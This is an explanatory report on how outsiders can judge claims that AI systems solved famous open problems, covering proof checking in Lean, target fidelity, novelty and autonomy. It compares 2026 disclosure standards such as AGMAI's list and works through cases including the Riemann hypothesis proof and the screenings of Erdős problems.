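# Judging claims that an AI solved a famous open problem: what must be published and how outsiders can check it

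## What is being claimed when an AI is said to have solved an open problem

An open problem is a question that specialists have stated and that, as far as they know, nobody has answered. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and individual researchers announced that AI systems had solved many of them, most often in mathematics. Those resolved in 2026 include the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that had resisted proof for more than fifty years; the Navier–Stokes problem, on the motion of fluids; and the Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of the prime numbers. Such an announcement, a claimed AI solution, asserts that the problem now has a solution and that an AI system produced it. Outsiders can often settle the first assertion within days but may have no way to settle the second.

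The Riemann hypothesis shows that a proof can be verified without establishing how much an AI contributed to it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic who had worked with its model Claude, released a proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement, and several checking programs had accepted the proof. The communities congratulated Alpöge and did not mention Claude. Nothing they examined shows how much Claude contributed, because the same code would pass the same checks whether Alpöge or the model had thought of every step.

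### The basic terms

A model here is a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text, including published mathematics, to produce text in response to text. The prompt is the text and files that start or steer its work. Wolfe's simplest definition of an agent, in *Agent Evaluation*, is a language model that autonomously uses tools in a loop. It calls a tool, then uses the result to choose its next step. The tools might be a web search, a programming environment or a proof checker. Tool access matters to a judge because a model that can search the web can find a solution that somebody else wrote.

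The harness is the software around the model that runs the agents, supplies their tools, passes messages between them and determines when to stop. It can be a large part of the system. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort ran on the order of 10,000 agents at once. It also describes a system called ProofCouncil, whose harness replaced a better argument with a worse one in a test on research problems. A success or failure may therefore be due to the harness as much as to the model.

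A model's reasoning record is the intermediate text it writes while it works, which a company may publish raw, abridged or as a summary. In its engineering notes, Anthropic uses "transcript" for the complete record of one attempt, including every tool call and intermediate result. The disclosure record is everything a claimant publishes about how a solution was found, excluding the solution itself. Outsiders cannot inspect a closed model, although they may be able to pay to use it. They cannot even use an unreleased model, such as the one that produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

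Lean is a programming language and proof assistant for writing exact definitions, statements and proofs. Mathematicians favor it partly for Mathlib, its large library of mathematics that the checker has already accepted. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives Mathlib as the main reason to use Lean. A statement and proof written in such a language are called a formalization. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking, because there are too many steps for a person.

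### Five claims in one announcement

In August 2026 Anthropic announced a theorem about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the object at the center of the Riemann hypothesis. The company reported that Claude and a member of staff had produced a Lean formalization. It explained that the theorem was an unintended by-product of a request to attempt the hypothesis itself, and that Claude had got there after "some encouraging prompts". It also took the result to show that AI models can extend the reach of mathematicians' ideas. Announcements like this one can carry up to five separate claims:

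1. The proof is correct.
2. It settles the problem that people meant.
3. The solution is new.
4. The model did the work, with a stated amount of help.
5. The result shows what the model can do in general.

To confirm that a proof is correct, either experts must read it or a proof checker must accept a formal version. A proof written in ordinary prose may contain errors. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean, covers the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of them because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

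Someone has to compare the formal statement with the original question to judge target fidelity, meaning whether the proof settles the intended problem. Even a small slip can change the problem. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a careless version of the statement is false, with a = b = c = 0 as a counterexample. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so. Even when the formal statement is faithful, people may disagree about what the original question was meant to ask. Scientific American reported that the Navier–Stokes problem had been solved as written, but treated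 whether this settled the problem mathematicians had understood it to be as a separate issue.

A proof checker can't show that a result is new. That takes a search of earlier work, preferably by people who know the field and look for the same idea under different names. In one project that Jiang and colleagues describe, researchers used AI to screen 700 conjectures that a database of Paul Erdős's problems listed as open. They counted 13 as addressed, but for eight of those, the solution was already in the literature.

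The autonomy claim is that the model did the substantive work without significant human intervention. Human intervention means any act by a person that could have changed the outcome, including giving a hint or choosing the best of twenty outputs. The evidence for autonomy is the prompts, the reasoning record and an account of who did what. Jiang and colleagues want a history of interventions instead of a label. It would record who picked the problem, supplied definitions or references, chose among lines of attack, corrected mistakes and wrote the text. Labels depend heavily on what someone counts as significant. A community wiki of AI work on Erdős's problems listed 116 problems under human–AI collaboration and 57 under AI alone, and the two categories differ in whether the human part was "significant". An absence of hints also doesn't establish provenance, meaning where the ideas came from,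 because a model can take a decisive idea from its training data or from a document it retrieved.

A claim of general capability needs a different kind of evidence, because one success doesn't show how often the AI succeeds. Anyone judging the claim needs to know how many problems or runs were attempted. OpenAI reported that it posed about 4,000 problems for its October collection and selected from the outputs, but readers couldn't have learned that number from the papers alone. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello et al., 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, objects to publicity that uses particular mathematical tasks "as metrics for the general reasoning capacities of commercial products".

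One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, a proof may be correct and new even though a person supplied its main idea, or a model may work entirely alone but arrive at a theorem that was published forty years earlier.

### How an open problem differs from a benchmark

AI developers usually measure models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a set way of scoring the answers. One benchmark, miniF2F, has a test set of 244 problems stated in formal language. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 88.9% of them, with up to 8,192 attempts per problem and one accepted proof enough for a pass. Readers of such a report can find out how many problems the model was given and how many attempts it had at each. They have much less of this information when an AI is said to have solved an open problem.

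An open problem has no answer key, so someone must judge a proposed solution from scratch. The proof assistant Lean has made this far easier for theorems. The lack of an answer key also helps, because a model cannot have memorized the solution if the problem really was open.

An open problem is also a single case, so a published solution does not show how often the model would succeed. It might solve the problem on every second run or once in ten thousand. The solution does establish that a particular combination of model, harness, people and computing power solved the problem at least once. For a problem that specialists had failed to solve for decades, this is a substantial finding, and a benchmark of problems with known solutions could not have produced it.

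The claimant chooses which open problems to attempt, which successes to announce and when, whereas a developer testing a model on a public benchmark doesn't choose the problems. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI timed its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture to coincide with the full public release of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes AI firms as investing heavily in pure mathematics as a way to benchmark their technology. The timing has no effect on the proof, but it makes the problem a poor sample of what the model can and cannot solve.

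Calling a problem "open" does not indicate how far a solution is from published work. Over the decades, mathematicians working on a famous problem prove special cases, reduce it to other problems and publish methods that almost work. A model may have learned from all of this, and a specialist can estimate how far its solution goes beyond the nearest published idea.

Jiang and colleagues cite an audit that confirmed 398 defects in five Lean benchmarks and their offshoots, including false statements and theorems with no real content. They also warn that high scores on miniF2F do not mean AI has broadly solved theorem proving. First Proof, a series of tests organized by mathematicians, falls between these benchmarks and open problems because it uses research problems whose solutions exist but are unpublished.

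### Checking, rerunning and explaining

Disputes over these announcements often turn on the word "reproducible", which can refer to several different activities.

Checking a result means confirming that the finished proof is correct. Anyone with Lean, the code and a large enough computer can do this without access to the model. Dozens of people checked Alpöge's proof this way by compiling it. A mathematician who works through the argument and rebuilds it independently learns more about the theorem, but still doesn't learn how the proof was produced.

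Rerunning a process means giving the same model the same prompt, harness, tools and budget. A second run may go differently because language models choose their words partly at random. Several runs would therefore be more informative than one, and would begin to show how often the method fails. If the model is unreleased, only its owner can rerun the process.

Explaining a process means saying which model was used, what prompts it was given, which sources it could reach, what people did along the way and what failed. The explanation doesn't have to let anyone repeat the run. OpenAI published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning with its October collection for a few results, including the Mahler conjectures on the volumes of convex bodies. Jiang and colleagues find these helpful for inspecting particular arguments, though nobody could replay the discovery from them. This kind of explanation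 is testimony, and how much weight it deserves depends on whether logs or other records back it up.

### Woit's proposal and the case against it

The day after OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objected that such announcements came with no information about how anyone had achieved the result. In *A Modest Proposal*, Woit (2026) argued that mathematics should adopt a version of the ethical standards of experimental science, which require experimenters to publish a description of their setup along with their result. A mathematician or company using AI agents would likewise have to explain in detail how they used them, whether or not the proof has been formalized. Woit wanted to know which agents and training data OpenAI had used, and what prompts it had given and when.

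Woit gave practical reasons for disclosing how an AI was used to prove a theorem. Other people could adopt the methods and improve on them. Dates and prompts would help to settle questions of priority, although he expected training data to make those questions hard. Journals could treat a theorem that came from typing "solve problem X" differently from one that rests on human work and insight. Experimental scientists disclose their methods mainly so that others can repeat an experiment before trusting it, but Woit set that reason aside because mathematicians can check a proof.

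Readers objected to Woit's proposal in the comments. Andrew pointed out that a computer-verifiable proof is already more reproducible than most mathematical research, and that nobody asks mathematicians to make their inspiration repeatable, when an answer may come after years of thought while they are putting the bins out. Michael Bussmann asked why anyone should demand more of a language model than of a person, who could truthfully answer that the idea came in the shower. He added that papers in experimental science seldom contain enough detail for an outsider to repeat the work, and that few people could afford $10 million of computing time even if they had every prompt. Woit replied to Andrew that his own proposal "isn't about reproducibility". He said mathematicians have new research tools and need explanations to understand what is going on and how to deal with it.

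The objectors are right about the truth of the theorem, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what its author remembers about finding it. Mathematicians also normally don't report how they found a proof. Klowden and Tao (2026) observe in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that the published literature concentrates on successful proofs at the expense of the process behind them.

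The objection is much weaker against the other claims involved in announcing an AI solution. A company that announces that its model solved the problem is making an empirical claim about a product, which someone who publishes a theorem usually isn't. The proof is no evidence of how much of the work the model did. The norms of experimental science fit the company's claim well because it concerns what a system did under certain conditions, so those conditions belong in the report.

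Human authors also have to disclose more than the story about the shower suggests. Convention obliges them to name their coauthors and cite the work they built on, though nobody asks about the moment of insight. Asking for the prompts and hints given to an AI is similar. Relying on trust causes problems among humans too. In the same comments, the computer scientist Peter Shor recalled a researcher who heard about another's problem and general approach and soon afterward posted a paper with a similar result. The other researcher could do little to set the record straight.

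Human-written proofs tend to include some of their motivation, and readers can ask the author questions. Klowden and Tao worry that a system trained only for formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but give little insight. An account of how the proof was found would add more to a proof like that than to a typical human-written one.

Woit's analogy has limits, however. Mathematicians have borrowed from the sciences before. After the computer-assisted proofs of the four-color theorem and the Kepler conjecture, they came to expect replicable code and additional data for sanity checks. Those practices addressed doubts about correctness, which Lean now addresses more directly. They show that mathematicians can change their reporting rules, but not whether they need this particular change. It is also uncertain whether mathematicians could enforce it. One commenter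 thought they had no leverage over the AI companies, and when the owner of an unreleased model explains how it reached a result, outsiders can search the explanation for gaps but cannot test it. In an update to his post, Woit noted that the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, formed to advise OpenAI, had also called for the release of details on how such results come about.

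## What the published standards ask AI labs to disclose

In 2026, mathematicians and computer scientists proposed at least four sets of voluntary reporting rules for AI-assisted results. Only one of them, written by the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), mainly addresses AI labs.

### How the advisory group came about

OpenAI reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September 2026, that a new internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems as well as Navier–Stokes. It had begun training the model on 28 August. The company gave no details of the solutions and said its staff were discussing how best to inform mathematicians of such rapid progress.

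OpenAI had already approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to form an independent body instead and invited others to join, according to AGMAI's introductory web page, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The nine members are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. Tillmann is a vice president of the International Mathematical Union, and Srivastava is an organizer of First Proof.

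Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the group grew out of OpenAI's response to *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a statement that nearly 8,000 mathematicians have endorsed. He says the members are unpaid and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public. He concedes that nine people are not a representative sample of mathematicians and that AI labs can ignore their advice or use it for publicity. He joined partly because he thinks mathematicians who refuse to tell a lab how to do better have little reason to complain about how it behaves.

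In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, issued on 29 September 2026, AGMAI first asks labs to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists cannot use. The rest is advice for labs that continue to do so. If outsiders could use the model, they could test its abilities themselves and would depend much less on the lab's account, so AGMAI's disclosure list is in effect a second-best option.

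More than 600 people replied to AGMAI's survey on how OpenAI should release its results. AGMAI says that "a clear plurality" of them supported its recommendations, but a plurality can be fewer than half. The respondents also chose to take part, so their replies are weak evidence of what mathematicians in general think.

AGMAI's disclosure list is for results that the people who prompted the AI do not understand. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the usual conventions apply: posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks.

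### What AGMAI wants with each result

For each result, AGMAI asks the lab to publish the name of the model, the prompts, a chain of thought, the time taken and the estimated cost of computation. These items let a reader begin to judge the claim that the model worked autonomously, but AGMAI defines each one fairly loosely.

A model's name lets readers see whether two results came from the same system, but tells them little else if the model is unreleased. AGMAI does not call for the version. The prompts show what hints people gave at the start. But in a system as large as the one OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes, the harness and the agents also write instructions to one another, so the prompts people typed may have been a small part of what guided the work. AGMAI does not specify whether "the prompts used" includes those other instructions.

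AGMAI accepts a summary of the reasoning record, which is often called the "chain of thought". It also strongly encourages labs to publish other material that helps explain how they got the result, such as the model's unedited first outputs. Time and cost figures help readers judge whether a university group could hope to repeat the result or only a large company could afford to. However, a lab could meet the request for these figures by giving the cost of the successful run and leaving out the failed runs before it.

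AGMAI asks labs to formalize proofs as far as possible and to include what others need to check them. One such item is a challenge file, a short file containing only the theorem's statement. A program called comparator can compare that statement with what the code proves. If formalization would cause unacceptable delay, the lab should release the paper anyway and state how far the formalization has got, for example that the formal proof is complete except for standard results mathematicians already accept.

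The lab should also document how it came to use AI on that problem. A lab that releases many results at once should also document how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty it tried to solve with its models without success. Because this second requirement covers only batches, a lab that announces a solution to a single famous problem can follow the whole list without reporting any failures, even though readers most need to know about failures when a lab reports a single success. The lab also decides which problems count as comparable.

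Some of AGMAI's requests concern scholarship more than disclosure. Before release, the lab should search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if its model found the same ideas independently. It should also have a model write up the proof as a conventional paper with a readable introduction. AGMAI accepts that current models may do both jobs imperfectly but still expects labs to try. It also wants labs to help fund efforts to understand the results, through existing nonprofit institutions that would decide where the money goes.

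### Three other standards

The Leiden Declaration of June 2026 is mainly for mathematicians. A working group of 16 people drafted it after a conference in Leiden the previous September, and 2,616 people have signed it. It calls on authors to include a section in their papers on the tools and computing resources they used. The working group expected its form to evolve and did not specify that it should include prompts or reasoning records.

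The Declaration is more demanding about credit. It says authors should search for the sources that made a result possible and, where they cannot attribute an idea satisfactorily, say so in the publication. The human authors remain responsible for correctness and citations. The Declaration's section on commercial AI applies the same standards, as a minimum, to collaborations between mathematicians and industry. A lab that works without outside mathematicians could argue that this section does not apply to it.

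In *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, published in August, Boldt (2026) objected that existing norms did not cover prompts or the exact software setup and did not require formalization. He wants authors to publish the exact versions of the model and any harness, every prompt, a formal proof, and an explanation written by a person. Two recent announcements had omitted the exact model version. The disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May also lacked the prompt, though it came with the model's reasoning document, while the cycle double cover proof in July did include its prompt. AGMAI's list, published less than two months after Boldt's paper, included prompts but still not the harness.

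Jiang and colleagues provide the most complete list. Their checklist has seven parts, and authors should either fill in each one or mark it as not applicable:

1. The exact problem, any formal version of it, and how somebody compared the two.
2. What the proof checker or other evaluator verified, with the library versions and axioms.
3. The models, prompts, tools, computing power, communication between agents, stopping rules and search budgets.
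4. The targets attempted, the branches that failed or that the authors excluded, and the denominator behind any success rate.
5. Where to find the code, logs, proofs and data, and what is missing from them.
6. What people contributed, including selections and corrections, and who is responsible for the final claim.
7. How the authors searched for earlier work, what reviewers found and which objections remain.

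Marking an item as not applicable keeps readers from assuming that an omitted item means there was no human help or there were no failed runs. Jiang and colleagues also want a "replay bundle" where it is lawful and practical: a frozen copy of the exact prompts, the raw step-by-step records, the tool outputs and the unsuccessful branches. An outsider could use the bundle to follow what happened in a run even if the model was unreleased, but not to find out whether a second run would succeed.

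The table compares the four standards. "Requires" marks something authors or labs should do under a standard, and "encourages" marks a weaker or conditional request.

| Item | AGMAI | Leiden Declaration | Jiang and colleagues | Boldt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Requires the name | Requires disclosure of tools in general | Requires available identifiers and settings | Requires the exact version |
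| Prompts | Requires | Omits | Requires; exact text in the replay bundle | Requires the exact text |
| Harness | Omits | Omits | Requires tools, communication and stopping rules | Requires the exact version |
| Reasoning record | Requires, but accepts a summary | Omits | Requires the location of logs; encourages the raw record | Omits |
| Time and cost | Requires both | Requires computing resources | Requires computing power and search budgets | Omits |
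| Formal proof | Requires as far as possible, or a statement of its status | Encourages where feasible and appropriate | Requires details of any formal check | Requires |
| How the problem was chosen | Requires | Omits | Partly covers, under selection decisions | Omits |
| Failed attempts | Requires for batches of results | Omits | Requires | Omits |
| Human help beyond the prompts | Omits | Omits | Requires | Omits |
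| Search for earlier work | Requires | Requires | Requires an account of the search | Has no separate rule |
| Human explanation of the proof | Requires labs to support it | Encourages | Requires naming who is responsible | Requires |

The most serious omission from AGMAI's list is human help beyond the prompts. For example, the prompts don't show whether a person chose among the outputs, and only Jiang and colleagues explicitly ask for a record of this. None of the four standards lists the model's training data as an item, although Woit had asked about it.

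The standards also disagree about whether anyone must understand a proof before its release. Boldt argues that an author cannot take responsibility for a proof without completely understanding it. AGMAI accepts that labs will release proofs nobody understands and asks the labs to help people understand them. Boldt's rule would delay publication of a correct but poorly understood proof for months or years, while AGMAI's would give mathematicians the proof immediately but leave them much of the work of understanding it.

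### The local smoothing proof

OpenAI's model found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October 2026. A Lean version followed a day later, and OpenAI published both on 26 October. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the proof together with results in complexity theory and quantum field theory, and described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI had also asked outside experts to act as "shepherds". They advised on how to release each result and would organize groups to understand them.

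AGMAI requested immediate release, and theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the request on Mastodon early on 27 October. The group expressed great respect for the scientists OpenAI had chosen but wanted understanding to develop in the open, with the same access for everyone. It noted that OpenAI had given the unfinished Lean formalization as its reason for waiting. OpenAI now said the formalization was complete, so AGMAI saw no scientific reason for further delay.

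Waiting for a formal proof spares readers from studying an argument that turns out to be wrong. But AGMAI's September list had already addressed this situation by asking labs to release the paper and state its formalization status. For local smoothing, formalization accounts for only about one day of the eight, since the Lean version existed by 19 October.

OpenAI's use of shepherds followed AGMAI's recommendations only in part. OpenAI supported human understanding, as AGMAI had asked, and took outside advice on the release. But AGMAI had also said that labs should not direct how that understanding develops, and OpenAI picked the people to lead it. Experts with early access can start writing explanations and follow-up papers before their colleagues have seen the proof.

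Outsiders can use the manuscript and the Lean code to check the theorem but not the autonomy claim. AGMAI's rule on failures may not have applied, because OpenAI announced three results that day and AGMAI did not say how many count as "many".

### The Riemann hypothesis proof

Alpöge released the code for his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November with a short personal statement but no paper. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the release as 175,187 Lean files and mentions no prompts, reasoning record or cost.

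That statement covers several items on AGMAI's list informally. Alpöge names Claude, a family of models, and says he had hoped since his student days to work on the problem. He also includes a timeline of the work, which runs from 6 October to 16 November according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It begins with an argument that OpenAI published on 6 October, so the ideas behind a proof by Anthropic's model came partly from a competitor's release. Claude compiled the timeline after searching for the relevant events. Alpöge warned that, for the parts where Claude was the expert, he was partly paraphrasing its summary and might have got things wrong.

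Alpöge says more about human help, although AGMAI does not ask for this information. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that he had the two of them try to combine two quite different ideas from a simpler setting and guided them to the right analogous situation. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". This is evidence that Claude did not work alone, and Alpöge did not claim that it did. But his account is one participant's recollection, and without the prompts or transcripts nobody else can tell how specific his guidance was.

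The release met the request for a formal proof but lacked the challenge file, which AGMAI expects the claimant to provide. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported that volunteers had added the file.

Alpöge withheld the prose version because he thought it would be inappropriate to post something so long and unreadable. The manuscript, which he had generated with Claude, ran to more than 250,000 pages. He promised to understand the argument better and write it up properly. AGMAI wants labs to publish a readable version from the start, even if it is imperfect, and encourages them to release the rough output too.

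Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide on 21 November, written with Claude and two other AI tools, and a 265-page version the next day. The longer version lists the published results that the Lean code uses, which is close to the literature search AGMAI expects from the lab. It does not replace the missing paper, because it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements without proving them. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a new Lean proof of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. The speed of these efforts suggests that Alpöge could have provided some kind of guide with the code, though a complete and readable proof would have taken much longer.

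Anthropic had released much more with its smaller theorem about the zeta function in August. Claude wrote a paper, and two Anthropic mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the work and its relation to earlier results. Claude's failure to prove the Riemann hypothesis at that time is useful context for the November proof, but AGMAI's rule would not have required Anthropic to disclose it because Alpöge announced a single proof.

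It isn't clear which of AGMAI's two sets of rules applied to him. He worked for a lab but took personal responsibility for the announcement, as authors do for ordinary papers. Yet he had not mastered large parts of the mathematics, which would put the proof among results that nobody yet understands.

### The labs' reasons and the replies

OpenAI and Alpöge have explained the timing and form of their releases, but public explanations for withholding prompts or raw reasoning records are much harder to find. OpenAI came closest to giving a general reason in its September statement. It wrote that mathematical discoveries may have a wide range of applications, so responsible deployment matters beyond mathematics, and that it was still working out how to deploy these capabilities more widely. This is a reason to be careful about giving everyone access to the model, but it has little bearing on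 whether to publish the prompt behind a finished proof.

A lab might have good but unstated reasons for withholding material. Prompts can contain other people's unpublished ideas, and reasoning records may reveal how a company trains its models. Jiang and colleagues allow for such cases by asking for the replay bundle only where it is lawful and practical, but their checklist would still require a lab to say what it left out. OpenAI's publication of the cycle double cover prompt shows that a company can sometimes release a prompt without disclosing the model version.

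Boldt worries most that prompting could become a secret art known only to insiders, as the solution to the cubic equation was when sixteenth-century mathematicians hid it. He answers the objection that a language model's output varies from run to run by arguing that chemists describe their experiments in detail even though chance affects the results, and that others could repeat a run several times and compare the outputs. He also anticipates the complaint about unequal treatment that Woit's readers made. He replies that authors who use AI do substantially less work than their colleagues and should face a heavier burden of proof, partly to protect referees from a flood of poor papers. This argument applies better to an individual who submits a weak AI-written paper than to a lab that has spent heavily on a correct and important proof. The argument about secrecy is the stronger one for the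 lab.

Some mathematicians object to AI labs working on advanced problems in private at all, and better disclosure would not answer that objection. After OpenAI's release of 6 October, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) argued in its *Statements* (2026) that the company had ignored AGMAI's central request, to stop testing advanced problems on internal models. AHM urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

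### Who could enforce a standard

AGMAI has no decision-making power at any company. In a comment on Hairer's post, Jerome Buzzi doubted that advice would help. He argued that if the labs had been interested in academic standards, they could easily have hired academics to teach them. If he is right, disclosure will depend on people who control something that labs or their staff want.

Journals have the most direct power over authors. Many already have guidelines on disclosing AI use, as the Leiden Declaration notes, and editors can refuse papers that do not follow them. The declaration's working group wants professional organizations to insist on publication in peer-reviewed venues. However, editors have no such power over a lab that only posts its proof on its own website, and a proof that passes Lean's checks will persuade most mathematicians without a referee's report.

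Repositories could act sooner, because a result can enter one before peer review. AGMAI wants labs to deposit results in scholarly repositories that no lab controls and that give each paper a permanent identifier and record later changes. A repository could require a lab to fill in fields for the model, prompts, cost and human help, or state openly that it is withholding them. Mathematicians from universities, government and industry who met at Harvard in October also favored new, curated repositories. Their report, Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), lists repositories for AI-generated results among the field's new platforms.

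A few famous problems carry prizes, and the bodies that offer them could require winners to explain how they used AI. For example, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The recognition would probably matter more to a large company than the money.

The Leiden Declaration asks funders to consider its values when they evaluate collaborations between universities and companies. This request would not cover work that a lab pays for and carries out by itself, such as OpenAI's work with its internal model.

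Universities could also change what they reward. Participants in the Harvard CMSA summit recommended giving less weight to being first to prove a result, particularly where AI tools can produce the argument with relatively little work. A hiring committee that followed this advice would need to know how much work the AI had saved, so candidates would have a reason to keep and publish their prompts.

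## Was the problem open, and is the solution new?

Outsiders can investigate whether a solution is new without the lab's help, because most of the evidence is in published literature. AGMAI wants labs to search that literature before a release, but a judge has good reason to repeat the search. In October 2025 and August 2026, mathematicians outside OpenAI pointed to earlier work that the company's announcements had misdescribed or left out.

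### How to check

The check has three steps:

1. Find out who called the problem open, and when.
2. Search for earlier solutions, including under other names.
3. Break the proof into its key ideas and compare each with the nearest published one.

Comparison with earlier work may show that the solution was already published, so the AI either located or rediscovered it. It may instead show that the method was published but nobody had applied it to this problem, or that a key idea has no known precedent. A single proof can mix borrowed and new ideas, so each idea has to be compared separately.

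A claim that a problem was open is only as reliable as the person making it. The evidence of openness was unusually good for the unit-distance problem, a question in geometry that an OpenAI model settled in May 2026. Paul Erdős posed it in 1946 and by 1995 was offering $500 for a proof or a disproof. A standard reference book calls it possibly the best-known problem in its field. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, recounts in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) that he put it on a top-ten list a month before the model solved it. An entry in a long list is much weaker evidence. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems, had to drop a question taken from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running list of problems in group theory, because the answer was already in the literature.

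A search by the problem's name can easily miss an earlier solution. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples from Erdős's problems. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers number 1089, though the paper's authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Number 397 is a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to number 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. Anyone searching therefore needs to try equivalent statements, older terms and more general theorems, and to ask specialists.

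### The ten Erdős problems of October 2025

Bloom started his list in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). By the end of October 2025 the site had 1,105 problems, 685 of them marked open.

That month Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician then at Columbia University, thought problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. He recalled in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* that he asked ChatGPT, and its reply mentioned a reference. He then searched for more with Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI. Their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten problems for which they found published solutions and ten others for which they found published partial progress.

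Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, described the work very differently in a post on X: "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems" (quoted in Olson (2025), *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*). Bloom publicly corrected him. GPT-5 had found papers that Bloom didn't know about, and "open" on the site meant only that Bloom knew of no solution. Weil deleted the post.

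"Finding" a solution can mean devising it or locating it in the literature, and Sawhney and Sellke had only located existing ones. Adding the words "previously unsolved" made an accurate report false. Olson exaggerated in the other direction by writing that the model had passed off answers from the internet as its own. In the case Sawhney describes, ChatGPT pointed him to the source. That was useful, since he had previously needed long Google searches to find such references, but it was not evidence that GPT-5 could solve open problems.

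### Screening 700 problems

Google DeepMind carried out the screening of 700 Erdős problems from 2 to 9 December 2025, using Aletheia, a mathematical research agent built on its model Gemini Deep Think. Aletheia includes a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language and discards those that look wrong. Mathematicians then examined what was left. Feng and colleagues report these numbers:

| Stage | Number |
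|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that the verifier passed as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the problem Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions, full or partial | 4 |

The earlier count that Jiang and colleagues cite had five new solutions. The version of 5 February 2026 has four, and the other nine were already in the literature. Before publication the number of new solutions had been as high as nine, and it fell each time the team showed the work to more people. Every reduction came from finding an earlier solution in the literature, and none came from a mathematical error. The team found that checking for earlier solutions, and making sure that each answer addressed the intended question, took longer than any other step.

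In five of the nine known cases, Aletheia itself identified the published solution. In the other four, it produced a correct argument, and people later found a published solution. Producing a proof is better evidence of the model's ability than retrieving one, though neither added a theorem to mathematics.

The four apparently new solutions were modest. Two settle only part of a problem with several parts, and the solution to number 652 follows immediately from published results. The solution to number 1051 comes closest to being original. It uses a classical idea, but the team knew of no human proof that directly inspired it. The team thought that none of the four would merit a research paper on its own, and that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

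Thirteen out of 700 is not a success rate. Jiang and colleagues point out that the 13 include solutions Aletheia only located, and that nobody had established that all 700 problems were open.

### How the Erdős wiki keeps count

The mathematician Terence Tao started the community wiki of AI work on Erdős's problems after the October episode. As of 30 June 2026, it listed 57 problems under "AI standalone" and 24 under "AI alongside literature", the category for AI solutions that have a counterpart in published work. Other categories cover literature searches, formalization, rewriting and computation. More problems are listed under literature searches than under standalone AI work.

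An entry can change category when somebody finds earlier work, so the standalone count can fall without anyone finding a mistake in a proof. Feng and colleagues name four problems, numbers 281, 333, 397 and 1026, for which people announced an AI result as new and later found a solution in the literature. The AI's proof for number 281 differed from the published one, so its argument may still have been new.

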